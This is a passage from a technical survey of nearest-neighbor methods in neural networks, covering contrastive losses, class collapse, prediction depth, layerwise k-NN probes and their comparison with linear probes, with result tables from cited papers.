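Khosla and colleagues also tried taking the average inside the logarithm. For vectors of length 1, the dot product determines the squared distance, so this version equals the soft nearest neighbor loss with $T = 2\tau$, plus $\log |P(i)|$. The extra term doesn't depend on the network, so both losses train the network the same way.

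Moving the average outside the logarithm changes which arrangements the loss favors. The table gives the figures for the anchor in three arrangements of the small batch, with $T = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

| Arrangement | Squared distances: cat, cat, dog | Chance of copying "cat" (NCA) | Soft nearest neighbor loss | Supervised contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cat close, one far | 0.2, 3.0, 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 1.60 |
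| Both cats fairly close | 0.8, 0.8, 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| All cats at one point | 0, 0, 4.0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

NCA and the soft nearest neighbor loss give almost the same value for the first two arrangements, because one close cat is enough to make the loss low. The supervised contrastive loss is almost twice as high for the first arrangement as for the second, because it is low only when all the other cats are close.

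The gradients differ in the same way. In the first arrangement, the supervised contrastive loss pulls the anchor toward the distant cat almost 60 times as strongly as the inner version. It even pushes the anchor away from the close cat, which already has more than half the total weight.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 network reached 78.7% accuracy when trained with the supervised contrastive loss and 67.4% with the inner version. Khosla and colleagues measured accuracy with a linear classifier on top of the finished representation, so this result does not show that the inner version is worse for neighbor voting. The supervised contrastive loss improved on ordinary training by 0.5 percentage points on ImageNet, 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100.

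The loss can also be used to fine-tune a pretrained network, as Beliz Gunel and colleagues did with language models in 2021. For tabular data, Ye and colleagues point to LocalPFN, a 2024 method that combines k-NN with the pretrained model TabPFN.

### A bonus for mixing the classes

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, trained networks to classify correctly at the output while mixing the classes in the hidden layers. The more obvious way to make neighbors support the prediction is to separate the classes at every layer.

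The idea came from measuring ordinary networks. Frosst and colleagues call a layer entangled if examples of different classes lie about as close together as examples of the same class, which gives a high soft nearest neighbor loss. They tracked this loss in the last block of a ResNet during training on CIFAR-10. After an initial drop, entanglement rose again in every layer of the block except the last, where it kept falling. The earlier layers seemed to be learning features that several classes share. (On MNIST it fell during training, probably because digits are already easy to separate by their pixels.)

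They then rewarded this mixing explicitly. With $\ell'_{sn}$ as the soft nearest neighbor loss at whichever temperature makes it smallest, the training objective is

$$\text{log loss at the output} + \alpha \sum_{\text{hidden layers}} \ell'_{sn}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Because $\alpha$ is negative, minimizing the total loss makes the hidden layers more entangled. The log loss still forces the network to separate the classes by the output layer.

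Frosst and colleagues argue that forcing each class into its own cluster can harm a network, because an input that belongs in none of the clusters may end up in any of them. A layer that mixes classes has to group examples by other similarities, which may help later layers. They compare the bonus for mixing to dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Dropout also makes the training task harder and often improves results on new data.

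The bonus raised test accuracy on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Best run: ordinary | Best run: with bonus | Average: ordinary | Average: with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.83% | 99.23% | 98.82% | 99.16% |
| Fashion MNIST | 90.42% | 91.48% | 90.25% | 91.06% |
| SVHN | 87.63% | 88.81% | unclear | unclear |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.78% | 91.22% | 89.71% | 89.90% |

The averages cover 100 runs for CIFAR-10 and four for the other datasets. The published SVHN averages are higher than the best SVHN runs and identical to the rounded CIFAR-10 averages, so they are probably a copying error.

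An automatic search over positive and negative values of $\alpha$ for CIFAR-10 also selected strongly negative ones. On SVHN, the network with the bonus began to overfit about 5,000 training steps later than the ordinary one. Frosst and colleagues deliberately used no other technique against overfitting, so the gain might be smaller in a network that already uses dropout or similar methods.

### What mixing does to credibility

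Frosst and colleagues next ran DkNN on both kinds of network and tested it with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause an error. They varied the strength of the alteration and plotted DkNN's average credibility against its accuracy. Credibility followed accuracy more closely in the networks with the bonus, including when the altered images came from an attack on a different network.

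The likely reason is that outliers have less support in a mixed layer. In an ordinary network, an altered image can land inside a tight cluster of the wrong class, where all its neighbors have the same label. In a plot of the first hidden layer of a Fashion MNIST network, altered images overlapped with real ones after ordinary training but formed a separate region after training with the bonus. Natural outliers showed a similar pattern at the output layer, where a network trained on house numbers with the bonus placed CIFAR-10 photographs in a separate cluster, while the ordinary network placed them among the digits.

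Mixing also reduces the support for ordinary inputs, so a raw count of agreeing neighbors would look worse. Credibility corrects for this because the calibration examples pass through the same mixed layers. But there must be a limit, because if the hidden layers mixed ten equally common classes perfectly, about 10% of any input's neighbors would have each label, and the vote would be uninformative.

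The evidence on outliers is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Frosst and colleagues treat perfect agreement between credibility and accuracy as the ideal, although credibility isn't a probability of being right. Each point in their graphs averages a set of altered images, so the graphs don't show whether credibility separates correct predictions from errors within a set. For natural outliers, they give no detection rates and instead show two-dimensional plots made with t-SNE, which can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

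On MNIST, Frosst and colleagues also tried replacing the bonus with one based on the triplet loss, which compares one example of the same class and one of a different class at a time. This did not improve credibility, so not every way of mixing classes works. They also measured entanglement in a network trained on adversarial examples to resist attacks. Its two convolutional layers were more entangled than those of an ordinary network (2.21 against 1.39, and 1.97 against 0.75), which they count as support for mixing. However, its fully connected layer was much less entangled (0.46 against 1.75).

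### When a whole class collapses to one point

In the small batch, all three objectives score best when every cat is at the same point. Researchers call this class collapse. It is ideal for the vote, because every neighbor of a cat is a cat. But if 1,000 cats share one point, they are all equally close to a new cat, so a list of the ten "nearest" is an arbitrary choice from the 1,000. If the new cat is a Siamese, any given Siamese is no more likely to be on the list than any given tabby.

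Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out when this happens. They combine a supervised loss, which pulls together different images of the same class, with a self-supervised loss, which ignores labels and separates every image from all the others:

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{sup}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{self}}$$

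With $m$ classes of equal size and many examples in each, the best arrangement avoids collapse exactly when

$$\alpha > \frac{m}{m - 1 + \exp\left(\frac{m}{(m-1)\,\tau}\right)}$$

For ten classes, the threshold is 0.80 at $\tau = 0.9$, 0.55 at $\tau = 0.5$ and only 0.00015 at $\tau = 0.1$, a common setting. With $n$ examples per class, $\alpha$ must also be larger than $1/n$. The proof assumes the vectors have enough dimensions, but the predicted spread closely matched that of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

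Avoiding exact collapse does not settle how much spread is useful. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at $\tau = 0.1$ and measured the within-class variance, which is the average squared distance between an image's vector and the center of its class. They then tested the network's representations with a linear classifier on each of 11 other image datasets.

| Self-supervised share $\alpha$ | Within-class variance | Average accuracy on other datasets |
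|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.4% |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.1% |

A moderate spread within each class worked best. With no self-supervised loss, two images of the same class were typically about 0.17 apart on a sphere where the greatest possible distance is 2, but accuracy on the other datasets was only about one percentage point below the best.

The small loss may be due to where Lee and colleagues took their measurements. Like Khosla and colleagues, they apply the loss function to the output of a small extra network, which they remove after training. They measured the variance at that output but tested accuracy on the representation before it, which may keep details that the extra network discards. A neighbor list drawn from the earlier representation could therefore still be informative. DWAC predicts in the same space that its loss function shapes,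 so a list that explains its prediction has to come from that space.

Collapse may depend on the training algorithm as well as the loss. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) counts a class as collapsed if no linear classifier can identify its subclasses in new data better than chance. The paper proves that minimizing a supervised contrastive loss does not by itself cause collapse, but that the solution with the smallest weights does collapse. Its experiments indicate that gradient descent tends toward collapsed solutions. Lee and colleagues point out that this analysis uses a variant of the loss that is rare in practice.

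### Keeping differences within a class

Adding a self-supervised loss is one remedy. Lee and colleagues describe another, which Yutong Feng and coauthors proposed in 2022. It pulls each example only toward its $k$ nearest neighbors of the same class. Much as in NCA, a Siamese cat then has to be close to a few similar cats but not to every cat.

A different remedy, by Mayee Chen and coauthors, adds a loss that pushes examples of the same class apart. Lee and colleagues show that this added loss, taken alone, can be lowest when examples of the same class are farther from each other than from other classes. Giving it too much weight could therefore ruin a neighbor vote. In their analysis, adding the ordinary self-supervised loss instead avoids this risk, because at the minimum of the combined loss, examples of the same class are never farther apart than examples of different classes.

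Salakhutdinov and Hinton had already tried to separate class information from other details of the image in 2007. They gave each digit a code of 50 numbers and applied the NCA objective only to the first 30. A second network had to reconstruct the image from all 50, so the remaining 20 could store details such as slant and stroke thickness. With three neighbors, k-NN had an error rate of 0.97% on the first 30 numbers. Its error rate on the other 20 was only 4.3%, so they still contained much of the class information.

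A classifier could use one part of a split code like this to vote on the class and the other to choose which examples of the winning class to show. The examples would visibly resemble the input, but they might not be the ones that decided the vote.

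## Following the vote from layer to layer: where a decision forms

DkNN adds up the neighbor votes from all layers, so its total doesn't show at which layer the neighbors began to support the final class. Reading the votes layer by layer can show this. A k-NN probe is a nearest-neighbor classifier built on the representations of a single layer. Using a probe at each layer gives a sequence of labels for the same input, and the label may change several times before it matches the network's decision.

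### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, summarize this sequence with a single number, the prediction depth, which is the earliest layer whose probe, along with every later probe, agrees with the network's final decision. Layer 0 is the input, so its probe compares raw pixels, and the last probe compares softmax outputs.

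Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a cat, and the probes give these labels:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label from the probe | dog | cat | dog | cat | cat | cat | cat |

The prediction depth is 3 because the probe at layer 1 also gives "cat", but the one at layer 2 gives "dog" again. If the last probe gives a different label from the network, the input has no prediction depth. Baldock and colleagues found this for fewer than one input in 10,000.

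Only the winning label at each layer matters, so a narrow vote counts as much as a unanimous one. With 30 neighbors, the vote at layer 2 might be 15 dogs, 14 cats and 1 truck. Replacing one dog with a cat would lower the depth from 3 to 1. Depth is defined by the network's decision, not the true label, so a wrong decision can have a low depth.

### Consistency, learning speed and margins

Baldock and colleagues measured prediction depth in two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and in a fully connected network with seven hidden layers. They used Fashion MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with $k = 30$. For each combination of network and dataset, they trained 250 models, each with a random 10% of the images held out, and 25 more on the full training set.

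In ResNet18, the average depth increased from Fashion MNIST to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is the order of difficulty most people would expect. The depths of individual images also correlated between architectures, more strongly between the two convolutional networks than between VGG16 and the fully connected network.

Depth indicates how much a prediction depends on chance differences in training. For each image, Baldock and colleagues averaged the depth across models trained without it and recorded the share of those models that gave the most common prediction. Nearly all models agreed on images with a low average depth. As depth increased, the lowest level of agreement fell roughly linearly. In a separate test, depth in one ResNet18 model predicted how well 24 other models agreed with each other. Low-depth predictions were also more likely to be correct.

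The networks tended to learn images with low prediction depth earlier in training. An image counts as learned at the training step after which its predicted class no longer changes. This definition applies the idea of prediction depth to training time instead of layers.

Low-depth images also had larger margins. The output margin is the gap between the two highest class scores, and the input margin is the size of the smallest change to the image that would alter the predicted class. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the output margin and −0.69 with an estimate of the input margin, both on a logarithmic scale.

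Baldock and colleagues tested the link with the output margin by training VGG16 to tell horses from deer, using a loss function and a training algorithm that do not encourage large margins. The average output margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the training images clustered by class only in the last few layers. But accuracy also fell, from 87.6% to 69.5%, so the clusters may have formed late simply because the network had learned little. The small margin can't be the cause by itself, because dividing the final layer's weights by 80,000 would shrink the margin just as much without changing any neighbors in the hidden layers.

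### Four kinds of example

Baldock and colleagues also trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 after giving 40% of the training images random labels. In the earlier layers, the probes tended to assign a mislabeled image, such as a frog labeled "ship", to its original class. In later layers, they increasingly gave it the random label that the network had learned. The network's own predictions shifted in the same way over the course of training.

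This makes it useful to compare an image's depth in models that trained on it with its depth in models that held it out. A trained network usually reproduces the given labels of its training images, so the depth in training measures how early the neighbors support the given label. The held-out depth measures how early they support whatever class the network predicts without having learned the image's label. Combining the two depths gives four extreme cases, which the table illustrates with the CIFAR-10 class "bird".

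| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Kind of example | Typical birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds flying against a blue background, which resemble airplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

Nearly every model mistakes the flying birds for airplanes, which shows that models can agree and still be wrong. The birds' neighbors support "airplane" from an early layer. Mislabeled images fall into the same group, so filtering a dataset by these depths could delete correctly labeled but unusual birds along with the errors.

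### When an early vote beats the network

Images that are ambiguous unless the label is given often have neighbors of the correct class in the early layers and of a wrong class in later ones. Baldock and colleagues selected the 100 CIFAR-10 images that best fit this description and classified them with the probe at layer 4 of ResNet18, which raised accuracy from 25% to 98%.

The selection explains most of this increase. A low depth in training means that the early probes give the correct label when the network has trained on the image. Early layers probably treat the image similarly when it is held out, so their probes tend to be right then too. A high held-out depth means that the network's decision differs from the probe's label at some later layer, and often from the early probes' labels as well. Together, the two criteria mostly select images that an early probe gets right and the full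 network gets wrong.

Nobody can apply the criteria to a new image, because its depth in training is unknown until someone labels it and trains on it. Baldock and colleagues also chose layer 4 after inspecting how the probes performed on this group. Even if the rule worked perfectly, 73 more correct answers among 50,000 images would raise accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. Baldock and colleagues present the result as an illustration and did not develop a practical method, but it does show that later layers can discard correct evidence that earlier layers contained.

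### Gradual and sudden changes

Prediction depth describes a single input. To describe a whole layer, Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, uses neighborhood overlap, the average share of neighbors that two layers have in common. If $N_l(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbors of image $i$ at layer $l$, and there are $n$ images, the overlap between layers $l$ and $m$ is

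$$\chi^{l,m} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_l(i) \cap N_m(i)|}{k}$$

A second version, the overlap with the labels, is the average share of an image's neighbors that belong to its class.

Doimo applied both measures to ResNet152, a network with more than 150 layers, using 90,000 ImageNet images from 300 classes and $k = 30$. The overlap with the labels was still only 0.10 at layer 142 and then rose to 0.72 within about ten layers, so the network did most of its sorting by class near the end rather than gradually. Up to layer 142, adjacent layers mostly shared about 95% of their neighbors, but just after it the figure dropped to 55% in a single step.

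The earlier layers still sorted images usefully, but more coarsely. By layer 97, most images fell into two large clusters, one mainly of animals and the other mainly of objects. By layer 145, smaller groups such as dogs, spiders and four-wheeled vehicles had separated, and individual classes separated later. Counting only exact class labels misses this progress, because other breeds of dog around a beagle don't count as matches.

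An overlap of 0.10 is also about 30 times what would be expected from random neighbors with 300 classes. Three neighbors out of 30 can win a vote if the other 27 are scattered over many classes, so some images may reach their prediction depth well before the average overlap rises. The images came from the training set, so the change might be less pronounced for new ones.

The overlap with the labels also rose late in other convolutional networks, and the rise tended to be sharper in deeper ones. It grew more gradually in a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. There, the overlap was already about 0.58 between blocks 15 and 19 of 24 and reached 0.75 at the end.

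In iGPT, a model that learns to generate images without labels, the overlap rose to 0.35 at layer 20 and then fell to zero at the output. The last layers have to predict pixels, so keeping images of the same class as neighbors no longer helps there.

### Altered images

When someone has altered an image to cause an error, the labels of its neighbors can show at which layers its representation differs from those of ordinary images. In the original DkNN experiments on traffic signs, the 75 neighbors of an altered image had more distinct labels in the lower layers than those of an unaltered image. The number of distinct labels fell toward the output for both. An altered image can thus have neighbors from several classes, including its true class, in the lower layers and mostly from the wrongly predicted class near the output.

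The explanation given with these experiments is that a small ambiguity in the early layers builds up until it changes the decision. The label counts fit this explanation but don't test it, because the mixed labels could also be a side effect of unusual pixel patterns that play no part in the error.

### Following neighbors through language models

Which labels to count is less obvious in a language model. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) studied multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, with the four answers to each question labeled A to D. They used a clustering method based on nearest-neighbor distances and compared the clusters with the subjects and the answer letters.

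When the prompt included five solved examples, early layers of Llama 3 8B grouped the questions by subject. The match between clusters and subjects reached 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Around layer 17 of 32, the number of clusters fell sharply, from 60–70 to 10–20, and later layers grouped the questions more by answer letter, especially in models fine-tuned on the task.

Neighbors voting on a question's subject would therefore agree early and stop agreeing in later layers, while neighbors voting on its answer would agree only in the second half of the network. Neighbors from the later layers may also make poor explanations. A question about chemistry and one about law can be close together because both have the answer B, which doesn't help a reader understand why B is correct.

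Even without labels, the neighbors in language models change with depth, and the change is similar across models. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared the ten nearest neighbors of each of 2,048 web texts across the layers of 24 models. For one text about ice climbing, layers 10 and 30 of Llama 3.1 8B had no neighbors in common. But layer 10 shared seven of its ten neighbors with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a model from another company, and layer 30 shared six with Gemma's layer 40. By chance, two layers would share about 0.05 neighbors.

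So the changes are not random noise from one training run, but they may not reflect meaning either. Many of the neighbors at layer 10 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein used the representation of each text's last token, which probably increased the influence of such endings.

Other researchers trace a prediction through the layers without finding neighbors. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes applying the final classifier head to each layer's representation and recording where the correct class first ranks highest. In the cat example, that would be layer 1, even though the label only becomes stable at layer 3. The head may also be inaccurate on earlier layers because it was trained for the last one.

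The tuned lens addresses this problem by learning a separate translation for each layer, which it applies before the model's output step. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) uses it to define prediction depth for language models as the layer after which the top prediction stops changing. On every task in the study, the model tended to learn examples with greater prediction depth later in training, as in the image networks.

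*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how much the later layers contribute and found no evidence of deeper computation for harder questions or ones that need more reasoning steps. The top answer can still change late on a hard question, because the candidates are closer and a layer's contribution can change which one leads even if it is no larger than on an easy question.

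### Inspecting individual cases

Averages over a layer can't explain why a particular image's label changes between layers. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) introduces DifficultyEyes, an interactive tool for examining these changes. It draws the probes' labels as streams that split and merge from one layer to the next, and removes images from the main flow once they reach their prediction depth. Users can select a group of images and see their nearest neighbors, and the distances to them, at any layer.

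The tool also compares an image's prediction depth with two other measures of difficulty: the labels of its neighbors in pixel space and how much people disagreed when labeling it. Meng and colleagues tested the tool on a VGG16 network with 89.93% accuracy and the CIFAR-10 test images, each labeled by about 50 people.

The network misclassified some images that were easy by all three measures. One was an airplane seen directly from the side, which hid its wings and made it look like a ship. Other airplanes were easy for people but had a high prediction depth, and judging by their neighbors, the network had apparently confused a vapor trail with a bird's neck or leg. In another group, including many cats, the probes in the inner layers gave the correct class but the network's final decision was wrong.

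A person forms these explanations after looking at a few neighbors, and Meng and colleagues say the explanations need further testing. A simple check would be to remove the vapor trail and run the image again. To keep the tool responsive, the researchers compress the representations and search for neighbors approximately, so the displayed neighbors may differ from the exact ones.

### How the measurement changes the answer

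The layer at which a vote settles depends partly on how the probes work. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, Baldock and colleagues found almost the same probe accuracies with 3, 10 and 30 neighbors, but changing the number of neighbors can still change a close vote on a single image. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) treat nearly tied votes in two-class tasks as invalid and leave the depth undefined, which avoids reporting a precise layer based on one neighbor.

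The effect of $k$ may be greater in other settings. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) used neighborhoods of 10 to 3,000 points to study how many dimensions the data locally occupy. The results with 10 neighbors were generally weaker and more variable, and in one model the ranking of the layers changed with the largest neighborhoods. These results suggest that any claim about a particular layer should be checked with several values of $k$, although the paper didn't test label votes.

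Distances can also mislead if a few examples are close to almost everything. At layer 34 of ResNet152, Doimo found one image among the 30 nearest neighbors of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. Such "hub" images mostly showed simple shapes on plain backgrounds. Their labels enter the vote on almost any input. Doimo used Euclidean distance, and cosine similarity might reduce the problem.

Where a decision forms also depends on how layers are compared, even within one network. In ResNet152, linear centered kernel alignment, which compares the overall arrangement of the data, showed layers growing steadily more similar to the output from early on, but neighborhood overlap with the output stayed near zero until layer 142. The two measures can disagree because the overall arrangement can change slowly while the closest neighbors change suddenly.

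Layer numbers also depend on where researchers place the probes. Baldock and colleagues put one after every convolution in VGG16 but only after each block of layers in ResNet18, so a depth of 5 doesn't represent the same amount of computation in both. They placed the probes before the ReLU step because accuracy was lower just after it. In a transformer, the choice of token matters as well. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) tested models that classify images using examples in the prompt. It assigned each representation to the class with the most similar average. The image tokens separated the classes about as accurately as the whole model did, but accuracy was close to chance at the token from which the model predicts the label.

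Depths are hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of classes. A random label agrees with the final decision half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten. In *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025), two-class tasks had much lower depths than the corresponding task with all classes. The two-class tasks used pairs of groups that were far apart, so they were probably also easier.

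### Separated classes and what the network uses

Prediction depth identifies the layer where the predicted class starts to win the vote among the input's neighbors and keeps winning. It can't identify where the outcome becomes fixed, because in a simple chain of layers, later layers receive only the information that earlier ones pass on. The representation at every layer, including the pixels at layer 0, therefore already determines the final decision.

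Later layers may still be essential after that point. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could separate the classes of three text datasets best in the early to middle layers of a language model, but the representations aligned with the vectors for the correct output words only in the final layers. Without those layers, the model couldn't output the correct class name even though its representations already separated the classes. Baldock and colleagues likewise warn that lowering the prediction depth is not enough for good accuracy.

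To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something and observe the result. Murali and colleagues did this with pairs of images stacked one above the other. Both halves predicted the class during training, but the top half was a shortcut that would not be available later. They measured the average prediction depth for each kind of image on its own, trained a ResNet18 on the pairs, then blanked out the top half.

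| Top half (average depth) | Bottom half (average depth) | Accuracy with the top half blank |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | 98.95% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Japanese characters (5) | 98.30% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Japanese characters (5) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.78% |

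With two classes, chance accuracy is 50%. The networks ignored the shortcut when it was harder than the real task and relied on it when it was easier. All six had about 99% accuracy or more before the blanking, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal which ones relied on the shortcut. An unexpectedly low depth can therefore be a sign of a shortcut, but only blanking the top half proved that a network depended on it.

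Interventions have also overturned a conclusion drawn from prediction depth. The probes give mislabeled images their random labels only in later layers, which Baldock and colleagues saw as support for the idea that early layers learn general patterns and later layers memorize exceptions. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on networks that had memorized random labels for 10% of their training images.

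They first reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training. Resetting the final layers had little effect on the memorized labels, even with weights from before the network had learned 20% of them. They then reset a layer completely and retrained it only on correctly labeled images, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabeled images their random labels. Because the layer had been retrained without those labels, the information must have been stored in other layers.

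Further tests traced the memorization of an image to a few neurons or channels, often about five, spread over several layers. This suggests how both findings can be true. A few activations in an early layer may identify the frog mislabeled "ship", while hundreds of others still resemble those of ordinary frogs. Distance depends on all the activations, so the nearest neighbors are frogs. Later layers can then amplify those few activations until the neighbors are ships, so the vote changes late even though the memorized information entered earlier.

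An intervention inside the network is informative only if it is selective. In a network where each layer feeds only the next, replacing an altered image's entire representation at some layer with the original image's would always restore the original decision, whatever the neighbors at that layer were. A better test changes only the part of the representation that carries the class or property in question.

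*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports a test of this kind on language models that reason at length before answering. A probe could read a problem's difficulty from every layer. Shifting the representations at layer 15 of a Qwen model along a direction the probe used changed the difficulty readings in later layers as expected, but the model reasoned for just as long as before. The model apparently did not use that direction to decide how long to reason. It may still use difficulty in another form, because the probe needed many directions to read it and the experiment shifted only one.

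## Nearest-neighbor probes and linear probes compared

Prediction depth relies on k-NN probes, and another kind of probe can place the same decision at a different layer. The usual alternative is a linear probe, which fits a linear classifier to one layer's representations while the network's own weights stay fixed. For each class $k$ it learns a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and it predicts the class with the highest score

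$$s_k(h) = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

A linear probe tests whether some direction in the representation space separates the classes, while a k-NN probe tests whether one class dominates an input's neighborhood under a distance the researcher fixes in advance. Either probe can succeed on a representation where the other fails.

### Two opposite cases

Suppose each representation consists of 101 numbers. The first is 0 for every cat and 1 for every dog, and the other 100 are random noise with a variance of 1. On each noise coordinate, the squared difference between two examples averages 2, so squared distances between two cats average 200, with a standard deviation of about 28. Between a cat and a dog, the average is 201.

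The class difference almost disappears in this noise. With 1,000 stored examples, half from each class, the nearest one has the right label only about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 60,000 examples, it is right about 56% of the time. A vote of the 30 nearest neighbors among the 1,000 examples is right about 60% of the time.

A linear probe can solve the same task perfectly by giving the first number a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0. Least squares finds exactly these weights from as few as 102 examples, because the probe has 101 weights and one constant to determine.

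Now suppose each representation has two numbers and the examples form four tight clusters. The cats are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the dogs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is the exclusive-or pattern, in which an animal is a dog if exactly one of its numbers is positive. An animal's nearest neighbors are all of its own kind, so the vote is right every time.

No linear probe can separate these classes. The two cat clusters average to (0, 0), and so do the two dog clusters, so any linear score has the same average over both classes. It therefore can't be positive for all the cats and negative for all the dogs. The best straight line gets three of the four clusters right, and logistic regression, which minimizes the log loss, does worse because it gives every input a probability of 0.5.

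A later layer could still use this pattern. The product of the two numbers is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so a layer that approximates this product makes the classes linearly separable. But the final representation of an accurate softmax network can't have an exclusive-or pattern, because the softmax head is a linear classifier.

### Probe capacity and the choice of a vote

In a 2016 paper, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used linear probes to study hidden layers. According to Baldock and colleagues, the two found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. Baldock and colleagues decided against using linear probes to measure prediction depth. In an appendix, they compare logistic regression with k-NN after each convolution of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Logistic regression separated the whole training set after the first convolution, while k-NN was less accurate until the classes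 had fully clustered.

They don't explain why this favors k-NN. But if a linear probe reproduces every training label from the first convolution on, nearly every training image gets the same very low prediction depth, so the measure can no longer separate easy images from hard ones.

Perfect separation at that layer is also weak evidence about the network. A linear classifier can split $n$ points in any way if they lie in general position in at least $n - 1$ dimensions. The first convolution of a standard VGG16 produces 64 numbers at each of 32 × 32 positions, or 65,536 in total, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The probe could therefore fit random labels just as well. Researchers call this ability to fit labels the probe's capacity.

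Testing on held-out examples guards against overfitting, which is most severe in small datasets. Baldock and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to a random half of the data and tested it on the other half. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) probed a model of the mouse visual system with 88 short videos of 11 moving patterns, using 2,000 activations per layer. They used logistic regression to test linear separability and k-NN to test local structure, and evaluated both on videos left out of the fit. With three neighbors, k-NN identified the pattern 41% of the time at the first layer and 73% at the recurrent stage. Guessing would be right 9% of the time.

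Baldock and colleagues considered a third way to measure an example's difficulty: leave it out of the training data, train networks of different depths, and find the shallowest one that classifies it correctly. This method needs no probes, but it takes a lot of computation, and an input that is harder than another for a shallow network can be easier for a deep one.

Linear probes can also miss changes late in a network. Doimo compared them with clusters based on data density in ResNet152 and a Vision Transformer. Once a linear probe's accuracy levels off, it cannot show whether examples are still moving into tighter groups in later layers. Because it is trained with labels, a linear probe can also divide examples that are spread evenly, with no gap between the classes.

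### Scores on recent vision models

For vision models that learn without labels, researchers often freeze the network, use labeled images to build a k-NN probe and a linear probe on its output, and publish both scores. The gap between the scores varies greatly.

In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of vision transformer on ImageNet. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, while DINOv3 learns to give matching outputs for different views of the same image. They also trained versions that started with four layers and grew by copying existing layers. "Stacking" copies the last four layers each time, and LIDAS copies four layers from the middle.

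| Model | Training | k-NN accuracy | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, large | Fixed depth | 31.4% | 60.3% |
| MAE, large | Stacking | 33.9% | 63.6% |
| MAE, large | LIDAS | 34.1% | 61.1% |
| MAE, huge | Fixed depth | 36.6% | 66.3% |
| MAE, huge | Stacking | 38.0% | 66.1% |
| MAE, huge | LIDAS | 34.6% | 68.1% |
| DINOv3, large | Fixed depth | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| DINOv3, large | LIDAS | 82.2% | 83.7% |

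For the large fixed-depth models, the gap between the two probes is 29 points with MAE and about one point with DINOv3. MAE is trained to reconstruct pixels, so its representations probably contain a lot of information about color and position that affects distances but not the class. A linear probe can ignore those details. Part of the gap also arises because the k-NN probe used only the transformer's summary vector, while the linear probe also used the average of the patch vectors.

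The best training method also depends on which probe is used. In the huge MAE, LIDAS raised linear accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered k-NN accuracy by 2.0. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues repeated the linear probe three times with very similar results, but those repeats don't measure how much the scores would vary across retrained networks.

Fuller, Lowe and colleagues found a similar reversal in *Masked Swingers* (2026). Their method makes two altered copies of an image and swaps their summary vectors before the network reconstructs the missing patches. A variant called Half-Swingers uses one copy's summary vector for both reconstructions. After 800 passes through the training data, Half-Swingers was 4.2 points ahead of MAE on k-NN but 1.1 points behind on linear probing (63.9% against 65.0%).

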